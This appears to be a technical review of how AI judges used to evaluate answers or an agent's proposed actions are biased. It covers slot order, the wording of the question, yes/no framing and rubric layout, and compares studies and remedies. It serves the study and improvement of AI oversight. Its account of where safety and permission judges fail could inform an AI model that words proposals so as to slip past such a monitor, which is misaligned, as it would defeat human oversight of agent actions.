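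A model can reverse its choices about equally often in two studies but show different amounts of bias towards one slot. The model tested in *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) compared statements for two political-science studies. When the order was swapped, it reversed its choice on 8.8 per cent of pairs in the first study and 8.5 per cent in the second. Its bias was about 0.036 towards the second slot in the first study, but only 0.003 in the second study.

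A judge may change its answer even when it gets the same question twice, so a reversal after a swap doesn't prove position bias. Interpreting a swap test therefore also requires the repeat flip rate. *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (2026) reports both for models that compare edited images. The judge qwen3.5 reversed its verdict on 60.9 per cent of pairs after a swap but on only 10.5 per cent when the question was identical, so random variation can't account for most of the reversals.

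### How many reversals random error can explain

Some reversal rates are too high for random error even without a repeat test. Suppose a judge has no position bias but makes mistakes, and chooses the better action with probability p each time, independently. Its verdict reverses if it is right and then wrong, or wrong and then right. The probability of that is

p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p) = ½ − 2(p − ½)².

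The last term subtracts a square, so the total never exceeds one half. It reaches one half only when p is one half, meaning the judge is choosing at random. If p differs from pair to pair, the average is still at most one half, because the total for each pair is.

A reversal rate clearly above 50 per cent therefore means that order affects the judge. A rate below 50 per cent doesn't rule out an order effect. For example, a judge that chose the better action in either order for 70 per cent of pairs, and whichever action was shown first for the other 30 per cent, would reverse on only 30 per cent of pairs, but position bias would cause every reversal.

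### A bonus for coming first

A simple model treats position bias as a bonus for whichever action comes first. It uses log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds of winning, because advantages add up on that scale. Suppose action C has a true advantage of 0.4 over action B, so that an unbiased judge would choose C 60 per cent of the time. The biased judge in this example adds a bonus of 1 to the action shown first.

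| Order | Log-odds that C wins | Probability that C wins |
|---|---|---|
| C first | 0.4 + 1 = 1.4 | 80.2% |
| C second | 0.4 − 1 = −0.6 | 35.4% |

The verdict reverses if C wins in one order and loses in the other. The probability of this is 0.802 × 0.646 + 0.198 × 0.354, or about 59 per cent. Without the bonus, random error would still reverse 48 per cent of verdicts on this pair.

Averaging the two probabilities gives C about 58 per cent, slightly below the unbiased 60. The shortfall grows with the bonus, and with a bonus of 3 the average is 52 per cent. Averaging the log-odds gives (1.4 − 0.6)/2 = 0.4, which is the true advantage, and the result is the same whatever the size of the bonus.

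This correction assumes that the first slot gives the same bonus to whichever of the two actions is in it. The bonus can differ from one pair to another, because it cancels within each pair. But suppose B gets a bonus of 1 for coming first and C gets none, perhaps because B's description is more vivid and affects how the judge reads the next one. The log-odds for C are then 0.4 when C comes first and −0.6 when B does. Their average is −0.1, so the correction wrongly picks B.

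The model also predicts how a judge behaves with most of the randomness removed. Researchers often set a judge's *temperature*, which controls how randomly it chooses its words, to zero. The judge then nearly always gives its more probable answer. In the case above, it would choose the first slot every time in both orders, so its repeated answers would agree, but its verdict would reverse on every swap. A fully deterministic judge with a constant bonus reverses on exactly those pairs where one action's advantage is smaller than the bonus.

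### Repeatable judges that follow the order

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, found judges of this kind when they tested 21 models at temperature zero, collecting about 541,000 judgments. In one set of questions, MT-Bench, judges compare chatbots' answers. Another, JudgeBench, has questions in areas such as mathematics and coding where one answer is objectively correct. The table shows seven of the judges. Repeatability measures how well repeated runs agree, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no more agreement than chance would produce. The figures for repeatability and the lean come from MT-Bench.

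| Judge | Repeatability | Lean | Reversals on MT-Bench | Reversals on JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 0.192 | 18.9% | 36.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.988 | 0.125 | 12.2% | 21.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.977 | 0.038 | 3.5% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.958 | 0.004 | 3.8% | 2.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.932 | 0.083 | 11.4% | 10.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.889 | 0.013 | 13.7% | 19.6% |
| Minimax M2.7 | 0.888 | 0.020 | 18.1% | 15.6% |

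Across all 21 judges, the lean ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash had the largest leans but were also the most repeatable judges in the repetition test, so a designer who checked them only by repeating the same questions would have thought they were excellent. Minimax M2.7 and GPT-5.4-mini had small leans but many reversals.

It is safer to compare judges within a column of this table than to compare one column with another, because the lean and the reversal rate are not on the same scale. Qwen 3 8B's lean is more than half its reversal rate, which would be impossible if both came from the same forced choices. Norman and colleagues measured them in separate runs and allowed ties on MT-Bench, which can distort both figures. A change from a win to a tie counts as a reversal. If ties stay in the total, a fair judge that declares a tie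 20 per cent of the time picks the first slot only 40 per cent of the time, which looks like a lean of 0.1.

Newer and larger models generally did better, but not always. GPT-5.4 leaned more than the older and much cheaper GPT-4o-mini (0.083 against 0.047), but it reversed on only 10.5 per cent of JudgeBench pairs, compared with 38.0 per cent for GPT-4o-mini. Among the 17 judges measured on both benchmarks, the average reversal rate was 9.9 per cent on MT-Bench and 17.3 per cent on JudgeBench, though Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro reversed less often on JudgeBench.

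These figures come from judges that had to answer with little or no reasoning. The researchers switched off or restricted the reasoning of several models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to keep the comparison even. The newest judges date from March 2026, so the results are only indirect evidence about later models.

### Reversal rates above one half

In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) found that judges reversed their verdicts at rates random error can't explain when the order of the answers was swapped. To test whether judges favour answers from models in their own family, they had four families of open-weight models compare each other's answers to 194 prompts in both orders. Overall, 55.4 per cent of verdicts reversed. Gemma 2 reversed on 78.8 per cent of pairs, Yi 1.5 on 53.4, Llama 3.1 on 47.3 and Qwen 2.5 on 42.1.

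The first slot won 77.8 per cent of all verdicts. That is a lean of about 0.28, roughly the largest possible with a reversal rate of 55.4 per cent, so nearly all the reversals must have favoured the first slot. To interpret Gemma 2's rate, Awuni and colleagues consider a judge that ignores content and picks the first slot with probability q. It picks the same slot twice with probability q² + (1 − q)², which equals 78.8 per cent when q is about 0.88. The reversal rates of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 are below one half, so it is impossible to tell from those rates alone whether the cause is random error or a milder position bias.

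All these judges are older models, and the main experiment ran them in compressed form, so their reversal rates are a poor guide to what a current frontier model would do. But newer and larger judges can also reverse their choices often when the texts are long. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, swapped the order within pairs of creative pieces averaging about 3,500 tokens (words or parts of words) and pairs of medical reviews averaging about 4,800. The judges received no rubric for this test.

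| Judge | Reversals on creative writing | Reversals on medical reviews |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.7% | 48.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 62.0% | 45.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 46.0% | 55.6% |
| Qwen3-Max | 43.0% | 38.9% |
| GLM-5.1 | 17.9% | 33.3% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 10.6% | 23.3% |

The rates for GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash are well above one half on creative writing. GPT-5.2's 55.6 per cent on medical pairs is less conclusive because, with at most 180 pairs, a true rate of 50 per cent could produce that figure by chance. Chen and colleagues tested one model, Qwen3-32B, both with and without reasoning. It reversed more often when it reasoned before answering, on 21.3 per cent of creative pairs instead of 16.0, and on 37.8 per cent of medical pairs instead of 21.1.

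Text length may explain why GPT-4o-mini reversed on only 12.7 per cent of MT-Bench pairs, where the answers are shorter. But the tasks also differ in other ways, since preferences between stories depend on taste and comparing medical reviews takes specialist knowledge. An agent's complete run is long too, so anyone who has a judge compare whole trajectories should run a swap test on trajectories instead of relying on results from short answers.

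### The same judge can lean different ways

Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Judging the Judges*, tested 15 judges in more than 150,000 comparisons on MT-Bench and DevBench, a set of software-development tasks. Most judges gave stable answers when they received the same prompt again. GPT-4o, for example, was almost perfectly stable, but it chose the same answer in both orders for only 76 per cent of MT-Bench pairs.

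Their measure of direction runs from −1, when every verdict follows the first slot, to +1, when every verdict follows the second. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.01 on MT-Bench and 0.22 on DevBench, while Gemini 1.0 Pro scored 0.30 and −0.05. Claude 3 Haiku chose consistently on 57 per cent of pairs in MT-Bench but only 23 per cent in DevBench, where it strongly favoured the second slot. These models date from 2023 and 2024, but later ones show the same dependence on the task. When Claude Haiku 4.5 compared summaries in *BayesJudge* (2026), it picked the second slot in both orders 794 times and the first slot in both orders only once. Norman and colleagues measured a small position bias of 0.041 for the same model on MT-Bench.

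A designer therefore can't look up a judge's bias in one study and correct for it elsewhere. Written criteria don't solve the problem either. *LLMAdBench* (2026) had eight language models compare chatbot answers containing advertisements on six fixed rubric dimensions. On average, swapping the order of the answers changed the verdict 31.4 per cent of the time, counting changes to or from a tie. The most consistent judge still changed its verdict 24.4 per cent of the time on average.

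Shi and colleagues also gave four judges three answers at once and asked them to pick the best. Each answer appeared once in each position. GPT-4o named the same winner in all three orders 68 per cent of the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 67 per cent, Gemini 1.5 Pro 55 per cent and GPT-3.5-Turbo 34 per cent. These figures are lower than the same judges' results for pairs, but the test is harder. A judge that guessed at random would be consistent on half of all pairs but would name the same winner in all three orders only one time in nine, so the drop doesn't by itself mean that choosing from a list makes position bias worse.

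### Do reversals matter if they happen on close pairs?

Judges tend to reverse their verdicts when the two candidates are similar in quality. Shi and colleagues found this pattern, but it results partly from their method, which estimated the difference in quality from the judges' own verdicts and counted each reversal as a tie. If a judge reversed on every pair, every candidate would have a win rate of one half, and the estimated difference would be zero even if one candidate were much better.

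Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, avoided this circularity by using human ratings. They had six fairly small models compare 200 school reading texts by how easy they were to understand, and 200 student essays by quality. On the reading texts, GPT-5.4-mini made the same choice in both orders for 66 per cent of the closest quarter of pairs and 96 per cent of the furthest quarter. The figures were 57 and 96 per cent for Gemma 3 12B, and 73 and 97 per cent for Ministral 3 14B.

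Their argument that these reversals do little harm comes from the Bradley–Terry model. If two candidates' log strengths differ by Δ, changing the winner of one comparison changes the log-probability of that result by exactly |Δ|. This change is close to zero for a close pair, because the model gives both results nearly equal probability, but it is large for a distant pair, where a reversal is strong evidence of a mistake. An ordinary reversal rate weights both kinds of reversal equally.

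Gemma 3 4B chose the same reading text in both orders for only 22 per cent of pairs, and whenever its choice changed with the order, it had picked the text shown first both times. Yet the ranking from its verdicts had a correlation of 0.68 with the teachers' ranking, close to the 0.69 for GPT-5.4-nano, which was consistent on 78 per cent of pairs. Reversed verdicts count as ties in such a ranking, and Gemma could tell apart enough of the pairs whose texts were far apart to put the texts roughly in order.

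Across the six judges and two sets of texts, consistency on distant pairs correlated with the accuracy of the ranking at 0.90. Consistency on all pairs correlated with it at 0.56, which was not statistically significant after Brocai and Becker corrected for testing several measures. With only 12 data points, this is good evidence that distant pairs matter but weak evidence that the overall reversal rate is useless.

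The argument is reassuring for someone who wants a rough ranking of many varied candidates and shows the judge each pair in both orders, because a text that ties with its neighbours is also compared with others that are much better or worse. It is less reassuring for choosing an agent's next action. The agent may have only two or four proposals, often variations on one idea, so most pairs may be close, with few distant pairs to correct the ranking. The agent also needs the best action, and the top two candidates may well be close.

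Two actions can also look close and have very different consequences. Suppose the agent writes two scripts to free space on the full disk. Both delete old logs, and they are identical except that one has a mistake in a folder name and would also delete the order database. A person who noticed the mistake would rate the scripts very differently. A judge that missed it would see almost no difference, so its choice could depend on which script it was shown first. A judge may therefore reverse its choice because two actions seem close to it, even when they are far enough apart for the reversal to do harm.

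Brocai and Becker's results show signs of this problem. Every judge they tested sometimes reversed its choice on pairs that people had rated far apart, and Brocai and Becker suggest that the models treated some of these pairs as close. A misplaced essay makes their ranking slightly less accurate, but the same kind of error in the disk example could destroy the shop's records. A designer who wants to know whether the reversals matter should therefore sort them by how much harm the wrong choice would do, and include test pairs that differ only in one serious consequence.

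### Comparing the remedies

The remedy that takes the least computation is to show each pair once, in random order. This prevents an agent's first idea from always getting the first-slot bonus, but each verdict is still as biased as before, and there is no way to tell which verdicts would have reversed if the order had been swapped. The other remedies use more information. The table shows how each one performs when the true advantage is 0.4 and the bonus is 1, a case in which an unbiased judge would choose C 60 per cent of the time.

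| Remedy | Calls for the pair | Result for C | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| One comparison in random order | 1 | Wins 58% | Hides reversals |
| Both orders, with reversals as ties | 2 | Wins 28%, loses 13%, ties 59% | Leaves many pairs undecided |
| Average of the probabilities | 2 | 58% | Understates the advantage |
| Average of the log-odds | 2 | 60% | Needs the judge's probabilities |

Calling reversals ties is the usual method because it needs only the verdicts. If each tie counts as half a win, C's expected score is 28 + 59/2, or about 58 per cent. This equals the average of the two probabilities, so the method understates C's advantage by as much as averaging does. Ignoring the ties overstates C's advantage. C wins 69 per cent of the verdicts that agree in both orders. The bonus cancels out, but C's advantage in log-odds is 0.8, twice its true value, because C has to win in both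 orders for a win to count.

*Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* says the rule filters out instability without resolving it. A judge that reverses on 60.9 per cent of pairs leaves fewer than four in ten with a clear winner, and those pairs are not a random sample. Awuni and colleagues found that judges gave answers from their own family an extra 6.7 percentage points of support when reversals counted as ties, but 21.1 points among consistent pairs alone. They warn against treating the higher figure as a corrected estimate, because the judges that reversed least contributed more of the consistent pairs. Still, counting reversals as ties had hidden some of the judges' preference for their own family along with their position bias.

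Averaging log-odds is a form of *calibration*, which means correcting a judge's probabilities for a known distortion. Zeng, Tendolkar and colleagues (2026) tested it on ranking search results in *LLM-RankFusion*. Their method takes the probabilities a model assigns to the answers "A" and "B" in each order, then averages the log-odds. It produced better rankings than treating reversals as ties for all seven models they tried. On a standard 100-point measure of whether the most relevant passages come first, GPT-4 rose from 72.0 to 74.6, Qwen2.5-32B from 72.4 to 74.4, and Llama 3 8B from 65.4 to 69.6.

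They also tried adding an example to the prompt in which the correct passage stays the same after a swap, but this was less reliable. It improved five models but made Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5-32B slightly worse. GPT-4's ranking improved, but its average answers now leaned strongly towards the first slot, when before they had hardly leaned at all. A judge therefore still needs to be tested after such an example is added.

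Calibration needs probabilities that, as Norman and colleagues note, most of the providers in their study don't give users. A designer could estimate them by asking the same question many times at a higher temperature, but that takes many more calls. Calibration is also difficult when a judge reasons before it answers. The reasoning has often determined the choice by the time the model writes "A" or "B", so the final probabilities may be near 0 or 1 and contain little information about how close the decision was.

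If only verdicts are available, an analyst can add the bonus to the Bradley–Terry model:

log-odds that i beats j when i comes first = λᵢ − λⱼ + β.

The analyst estimates β, the bonus for the first slot, along with the log strengths λ. Statisticians have used such order terms since at least the 1970s, and *DIAL* (2026) applies the idea to language models. The order of the actions must vary enough in the data. If C always comes before B and the judge makes no other comparisons, an advantage of 0.4 for C with a bonus of 1 produces the same verdicts as an advantage of 1.4 with no bonus.

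This approach makes a stronger assumption than averaging log-odds within a pair, because a single β has to fit every pair the judge sees. Brocai and Becker's results show that this assumption can fail badly across tasks. When GPT-5.4-mini reversed, it favoured the first slot on 97 per cent of the reading texts but only 3 per cent of the essays. A single β fitted to both tasks could be close to zero and leave most of the bias in place. Separate terms for each judge and type of task would help, if there are enough comparisons to estimate them.

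The best remedy also depends on what happens after the verdict. Calibration picks a winner in most reversals, which is useful when a search engine has to rank one passage above another. With the two scripts for the full disk, it would narrowly favor one script even though the judge had failed to see the difference between them. A designer can use the calibrated score to rank actions that are easy to undo, but should treat a reversal as a reason to stop when either action could do lasting damage. The agent could then run a harmless check, such as listing the files each script would delete, or ask a person to decide.

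## Experiments with AI judges: the wording of the question, the actions and the criteria

Swapping two actions changes only their order, so it should not change a judge's verdict. Rewording is harder to test because new words can add new facts. Experiments show that AI models change their answers when the wording changes, but most of these experiments use sums, fairness questions and moral dilemmas, not agents' proposals.

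### Three places where the wording can change

A designer can reword the question, the descriptions of the actions or the rubric. The table gives a matched pair of prompts for each, showing only the line that changes. In the second row, the server deletes the debug lines every night unless someone renews a hold on them.

| What changes | One version | Other version |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Which action meets the criteria better? | Which action meets the criteria worse? |
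| Action | Let the hold on the debug lines lapse, so that tonight's clean-up deletes them. | Delete the debug lines in tonight's clean-up by not renewing the hold on them. |
| Rubric | Recoverability: 1 = no lines survive; 2 = some survive; 3 = all survive. | Recoverability: 3 = all lines survive; 2 = some survive; 1 = none survive. |

If a judge answers "1" to one version of the question, it should answer "2" to the other, unless it rates the actions as equally good. In the other two rows, its verdict should stay the same.

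Position bias can look like a framing effect, because a judge that always answers "1" picks the same action whether it is asked which is better or which is worse. If the designer asks both questions with the actions in both orders and averages the results, any remaining difference between the questions is probably due to their wording.

### Questions with a right answer

Shafiei, Saffari and Moosavi (2025), in *More or Less Wrong*, gave six models 300 comparisons that simple arithmetic could settle. Each comparison described two people, for example by how many hours they spent cleaning on different days, and the model said whether the second person's total was more than, less than or equal to the first's. Each comparison has only one correct answer, so a model that changes its answer to the same comparison has made an error.

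The researchers wrote 14 versions of each prompt. Some were neutral, while others put "more", "less" or "equal" into a question ("Did Person A spend more…") or a hint ("Person A often spends more…"). The extra sentence came at the beginning or end of the prompt.

The error rate for "more" was the number of wrong "more" answers divided by the number of problems for which "more" was wrong. The rates for "less" and "equal" were calculated the same way. Random guessing would give a rate of about 33 per cent for each answer. With neutral wording at the beginning, the rate for "more" ranged from 26 per cent for Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 93 per cent for Qwen2.5-3B, so neutral wording doesn't guarantee unbiased answers. Models rarely gave a wrong "equal" to neutral prompts, but cues containing the word "equal" raised that rate to as much as 94 per cent.

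Shafiei and colleagues conclude that a cue word biases answers towards that word. This is true of most of the models, but Sonnet's results fit this pattern less clearly. The table shows how often Sonnet wrongly answered "more" when the cue came at the end.

| Cue | Wrong "more" answers |
|---|---|
| None | 45.5% |
| Question with "more" | 20.2% |
| Question with "less" | 31.5% |
| Hint with "more" | 24.9% |
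| Hint with "less" | 58.2% |

The hint with "less" produced more than twice as many wrong "more" answers as the hint with "more", possibly because the hints describe Person A, while the answer describes Person B. If A often spends less, B probably spends more, so Sonnet may have responded to what the hint implied rather than to the word itself. The hint also adds a claim about A's habits, so it changes more than the wording, although a model that calculated the answer could ignore that claim.

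Asking the models to reason step by step brought most of the error rates below 30 per cent. The improvement was less reliable when the models had to give their reasoning and answer in a fixed data format. Some then did the sum correctly but reported it the wrong way round, writing that A spent less when the required answer was that B spent more. An agent's software often needs verdicts in a fixed format, so a designer should check that the verdict matches the reasoning. The models date from May 2025 or earlier, and current judges may make far fewer of these errors.

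### Positive and negative questions

Lim, Kim and Whang (2026), in *DeFrame*, tested whether models show more social bias when a question is positive or negative. In one of their benchmarks, BBQ, a short scenario describes people from two social groups and asks a question that the scenario does not answer. The right answer is always "unknown". The bias score is positive when the model's answers follow a stereotype and negative when they go against it. The researchers define

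framing disparity = bias with positive wording − bias with negative wording.

Across eight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, bias on BBQ was on average twice as large with negative wording as with positive wording. Llama 3.2 3B scored −13.3 on positive questions about disability and 28.1 on negative ones, a disparity of −41.4. On another benchmark, whose prompts invite harmful replies, all eight models gave more harmful replies to the positive wording. A designer therefore can't assume that negative wording is always riskier.

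The remedy, also called DeFrame, has the model answer the question, rewrite it with the opposite wording, write a short guideline for answering both versions fairly, and then revise its first answer. This takes four calls instead of one. On BBQ it reduced the disparity by an average of 92 per cent and the bias by 93 per cent. Other prompts designed to reduce bias often lowered average bias without closing the gap between the two wordings.

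Tests of the separate steps show that revision alone can produce much of the gain. For Llama 3.1 8B, revision alone reduced the disparity on race from 6.0 to 1.0, and the full method reduced it only slightly further, to 0.8. On gender, however, revision alone increased the disparity from 3.9 to 5.1, while the full method reduced it to 2.5.

It is unclear how well this would work for choosing actions. A method that makes a model more cautious will do well on questions where "unknown" is always right, even if it doesn't improve the model's judgement. A judge choosing between deleting the logs and moving them may not have the option of answering "unknown".

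### Preferring inaction and answering "no"

Descriptions of actions often differ in whether the agent does something or lets it happen. *Omission bias* is a preference for harm caused by inaction over equal or smaller harm caused by action. *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) tested models for this bias and for *yes–no bias*, a tendency to favor either "yes" or "no" however the question is worded.

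The first study described in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) compared four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, with 285 people in the United States. The questions included 13 moral dilemmas, such as whether to report wrongdoing at work. The models favoured inaction more than the people did, whether or not acting would break a moral rule, so respect for rules does not fully explain the preference.

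The models also tended to answer "no", even when answering "yes" to a reworded question would have meant the same thing. Both biases appeared again in a study with reworded dilemmas and 474 new participants, and in another that used everyday disputes from Reddit. The human participants showed no comparable yes–no bias.

The last study compared versions of Llama 3.1 to look for a cause of the omission and yes–no biases. Both biases were strong in the version trained as a chatbot, but not in the version without that training or in one trained on data from psychology experiments. Chatbot training may therefore create these biases, though a comparison within one model family can't show that it generally does.

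*Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) also reports that models lean towards "no", whether that answer meant agreeing or disagreeing. In English, replacing neutral options labelled A and B with "yes" and "no" increased the number of answers that meant "no" by 31 to 203 per cent, depending on the model.

A judge that leans towards answering "no" could make the same safety check too strict or too lax, depending on how the question is worded. If the question is "Is this action within the agent's permissions?", the judge will block too many actions. If it is "Does this action exceed the agent's permissions?", the judge will let too many through.

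Omission bias is easier to defend. Some preference for inaction is sensible because an agent that waits can often still act later, while one that deletes a file may be unable to recover it. But a designer who uses "do nothing" as the zero point for a ranking should check that the judge also considers the downsides of waiting. Otherwise, the judge may rate too many useful actions below inaction.

### Yes–no bias in newer models

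A model that answers "yes" affirms the statement in the question, uses a particular word, and picks an option from a particular place in the prompt. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) separated these three things in 1.35 million trials of ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Luna. The prompts asked whether the model approved of a course of action or opposed it, with "yes" listed before or after "no". Other versions used neutral labels such as A and B.

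The basic measure is how often a model backs a course when "yes" backs it, minus how often it does so when "no" backs it. A consistent judge scores 0, and a judge that always answers "no" scores −1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning scored −0.91 when "yes" came first. Huang's figures imply a score of −0.49 when "no" came first. The effect of the word is the average of the two scores, and the effect of position is half the difference:

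word = (−0.91 − 0.49)/2 = −0.70

position = (−0.91 + 0.49)/2 = −0.21.

Sonnet was therefore strongly biased towards the word "no" and less strongly towards the option printed last. These estimates come from fewer usable answers than Huang had planned.

With its reasoning effort set to none, GPT-5.6-Luna scored only −0.08 on the same measure, so it would have passed a test that only compared "approve" with "oppose". But with neutral labels, it had a bias of 0.42 towards affirming whatever the question proposed. A bias towards the word "no" may have hidden this in its yes-or-no answers. In the permission check, a judge that favours affirming could tend to agree both that an action is within the agent's permissions and that it exceeds them.

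More reasoning reduced some of these biases but didn't reliably remove them. Sonnet 4.5's score moved 0.70 closer to zero with reasoning switched on. Luna's bias towards affirming fell from 0.42 to 0.22 as its reasoning effort increased, but its score on the basic measure hardly changed, so that score alone would not have shown the improvement.

Wording mattered most when the model was nearly undecided. Huang describes this with a logistic curve much like the one for a first-slot bonus:

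p = 1 / (1 + e^−((θ ± m)/s)).

Here p is the probability that the model backs an action, and θ is the model's preference as measured by separate ratings, from −1 to 1. The parameter m is the size of the framing effect, and s is how gradually the model moves from rejecting an action to backing it. If m and s are both 0.2, a change of wording raises p from 27 to 73 per cent for an undecided model (θ = 0), but only from 95 to 99 per cent when θ is 0.8.

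A test that contains only easy choices can hide a framing effect. Gemini 3 Flash looked almost unaffected overall, but only three of the 18 dilemmas were close decisions for it. A test should include pairs of actions that the judge has trouble choosing between.

Huang changed the form of the question and the answers but never reworded the stories. The results show that yes–no bias persists in some 2026 models, but they don't show whether omission bias does.

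### The layout of the rubric

The order of the scores in a rubric can affect which score a judge gives. Xu and colleagues tested six open-weight judges that scored one text at a time on a scale with a description for each score. They rotated the order of the scores so that each one appeared equally often in each place. On a five-point scale, an unbiased judge would then choose the score in each place 20 per cent of the time.

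When scoring news summaries, Gemma 3 27B chose the score listed last 31.4 per cent of the time and the one listed first only 11.5 per cent. GPT-OSS-20B had the opposite bias, choosing the first score 27.8 per cent of the time and the last 16.8 per cent. GPT-OSS-120B chose each about 20 per cent of the time. If a rubric for recoverability listed the highest score first, GPT-OSS-20B would tend to score actions higher and Gemma lower.

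Changing the number of points on the scale didn't remove the bias. For five of the six judges, the bias was smallest on a three- or five-point scale and largest on a two- or nine-point scale. Splitting a criterion into yes-or-no checks, which are two-point scales, may therefore make the bias worse.

The researchers compared scores averaged over ten different orders with scores from one fixed order repeated ten times. The top candidate of four differed on 15 to 41 per cent of prompts, depending on the judge and the dataset. A bias that raised every candidate's score equally would have left the ranking unchanged.

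Some of those changes may result from breaking ties. A judge given the same order repeatedly at temperature zero returns nearly the same whole-number score each time, so two candidates can easily tie. Averaging over different orders produces fractional scores that separate them. This could help explain why even GPT-OSS-120B, which had the weakest bias, changed its top candidate on 21 to 38 per cent of prompts.

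When a judge scores several criteria at once, their order also affects the scores. The effect was significant in 58 of 60 combinations of judge and criterion. In the most extreme case, moving a criterion changed its average score by 0.80 points on a five-point scale. Moving permission from the top of a rubric to the bottom could therefore change the permission scores, even if no definition changes.

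In *LLM Judges Are Unreliable*, Padolsey reports similar problems from tests for the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation. One judge gave an argument 5 out of 5 for clarity when that was the only criterion, but 4 when it scored several criteria together. Changing the scale had a larger effect. Models rating how sexist a text was gave an average of 1.68 on a scale from 1 to 5, but 3.17 on a scale from A to E, where A meant the most sexist.

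Padolsey suggests that models associate high numbers with good things and are therefore less likely to give a high number for a fault. That is plausible, but the letters also put the most severe rating first, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the symbols from that of their order. The same problem could arise if one rubric measured how much damage an action might do and another measured how safe it was.

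The tests covered about a dozen models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and Padolsey gives no margins of error. The results are more useful as a list of things to check than as estimates for current judges. Neither Padolsey nor Xu and colleagues report a test that changes only a criterion's name, such as from "recoverability" to "data loss".

### When rewording changes the facts

A changed verdict is a mistake only if both versions give the judge the same relevant information. Even a study designed to test framing can fail to meet this condition. One of Lim and colleagues' examples pairs "men are more rational than women" with "women are more emotional than men". Both are stereotypes, but neither implies the other, because someone can be both rational and emotional. "A is better than B" and "B is worse than A" are much closer in meaning.

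Descriptions of actions are especially prone to this problem. "Let the hold lapse" could suggest that another team still has until tonight to renew it, while "delete the debug lines" suggests that the agent has already decided. If renewal is possible, both versions should mention it. The verb can also directly affect whether an action seems to meet a criterion. The agent's instructions allow it to "trim log files", so calling the deletion of whole files "trimming" makes it sound permitted, even though the files are deleted whichever verb is used.

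The agent's own wording can be useful evidence. An agent that calls a folder "junk" may not have checked what is in it, so a judge could reasonably trust its proposal less. A neutral description would remove this evidence. To test the effect of wording alone, the designer should tell the judge that someone other than the agent wrote the descriptions, and should include the exact command in both versions.

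As a further check, people who each see only one version can list what the action would do, what would survive, who has agreed and who could undo it. If the lists differ between versions, the pair is unsuitable for measuring a framing effect, though it may still be useful for finding unclear descriptions.

### Comparing the remedies

Telling a judge to ignore the layout is easy but did little or no good in these tests. In one of Padolsey's tests, an instruction to avoid position biases increased the preference for the second option by more than 5 percentage points. Xu and colleagues tried several changes to the prompt and estimated how strongly the judge favored each listed position, apart from the score printed there. The table compares the spread of those estimates under the changed prompts with the spread under the ordinary prompt.

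| Change to the prompt | Bias compared with the ordinary prompt |
|---|---|
| Write the scale as prose instead of a list | 121% |
| Tell the judge to ignore the order | 99% |
| Show the judge its earlier score and ask again | 94% |
| Ask for step-by-step checking | 92% |
| Add worked examples for both ends of the scale | 66% |

Worked examples reduced the bias most, but about two-thirds of it remained. In Padolsey's tests, labels with no natural order, such as "ID_123", reduced the preference for the second option by 4 to 7 points, but a clear preference often remained. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that even replacing "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)" could change models' answers. A neutral template keeps the wording the same for every pair, but it can still bias every verdict in the same way.

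Averaging over several layouts has better support. In Xu and colleagues' tests of score order, averaging significantly improved agreement with human ratings in 8 of 12 combinations of judge and dataset. Random orders worked about as well as balanced ones. Averaging over three orders gave 70 per cent of the improvement from ten, while repeating one order ten times gave 8 per cent.

Averaging over paraphrases is harder than balancing the positions of five scores, because there is no complete list of ways to describe an action. Five paraphrases that all emphasise lost log lines will share the same bias, and averaging them won't remove it. It is safer to write versions that emphasise opposite outcomes, such as one that counts lost lines and one that counts surviving lines. DeFrame also uses opposite wordings, but asks the model to reconcile them instead of averaging its answers.

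Free-text answers remove the need for fixed options. Huang let models state their decision in their own words, and two judges from different model families then classified each answer. One judge came from a company that also made several of the models being tested. Both judges found a clear decision in 97.5 per cent of 23,035 answers and never assigned opposite decisions to the same answer. For a typical model, the results correlated at 0.87 with its separate ratings. This approach avoids bias from the words "yes" and "no" and from their order, but a slanted description of the action could still influence the decision.

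The most direct remedy for slanted descriptions is to state each effect in the same form for every action. In the disk example, each description would list the number of lines deleted, the number kept, the time needed, the teams that have agreed and the steps for undoing the action. None of the studies above tests this remedy. It would prevent one action from appearing only as a gain and another only as a loss, but the designer would still choose which effects to include and in what order.

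These studies also don't keep the rubric fixed while rewording actions proposed by a working agent. Such a test could take pairs of recorded commands, describe each command in two ways, ask for a verdict in both orders, and compare the rate of changed verdicts with the repeat flip rate. It should also include pairs in which the command itself changes in an important way, because otherwise a judge that ignored everything it read would get a perfect score.

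## Repeated tests of the same judge: scores, choices and cycles

A changed verdict after rewording means little unless the designer knows how often verdicts change without rewording. The designer can measure this by asking one judge many related questions, which can also reveal scores that contradict choices and choices that form cycles. These tests take little effort to run because they don't require correct answers to compare against.

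### The same question fifty times

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compare two answers to each of 29 tasks in areas such as coding, writing and ethics. Each model judged every pair 50 times and could choose either answer or a tie. The study defines the flip rate for a pair as

1 − (verdicts for the most common outcome) / (all verdicts).

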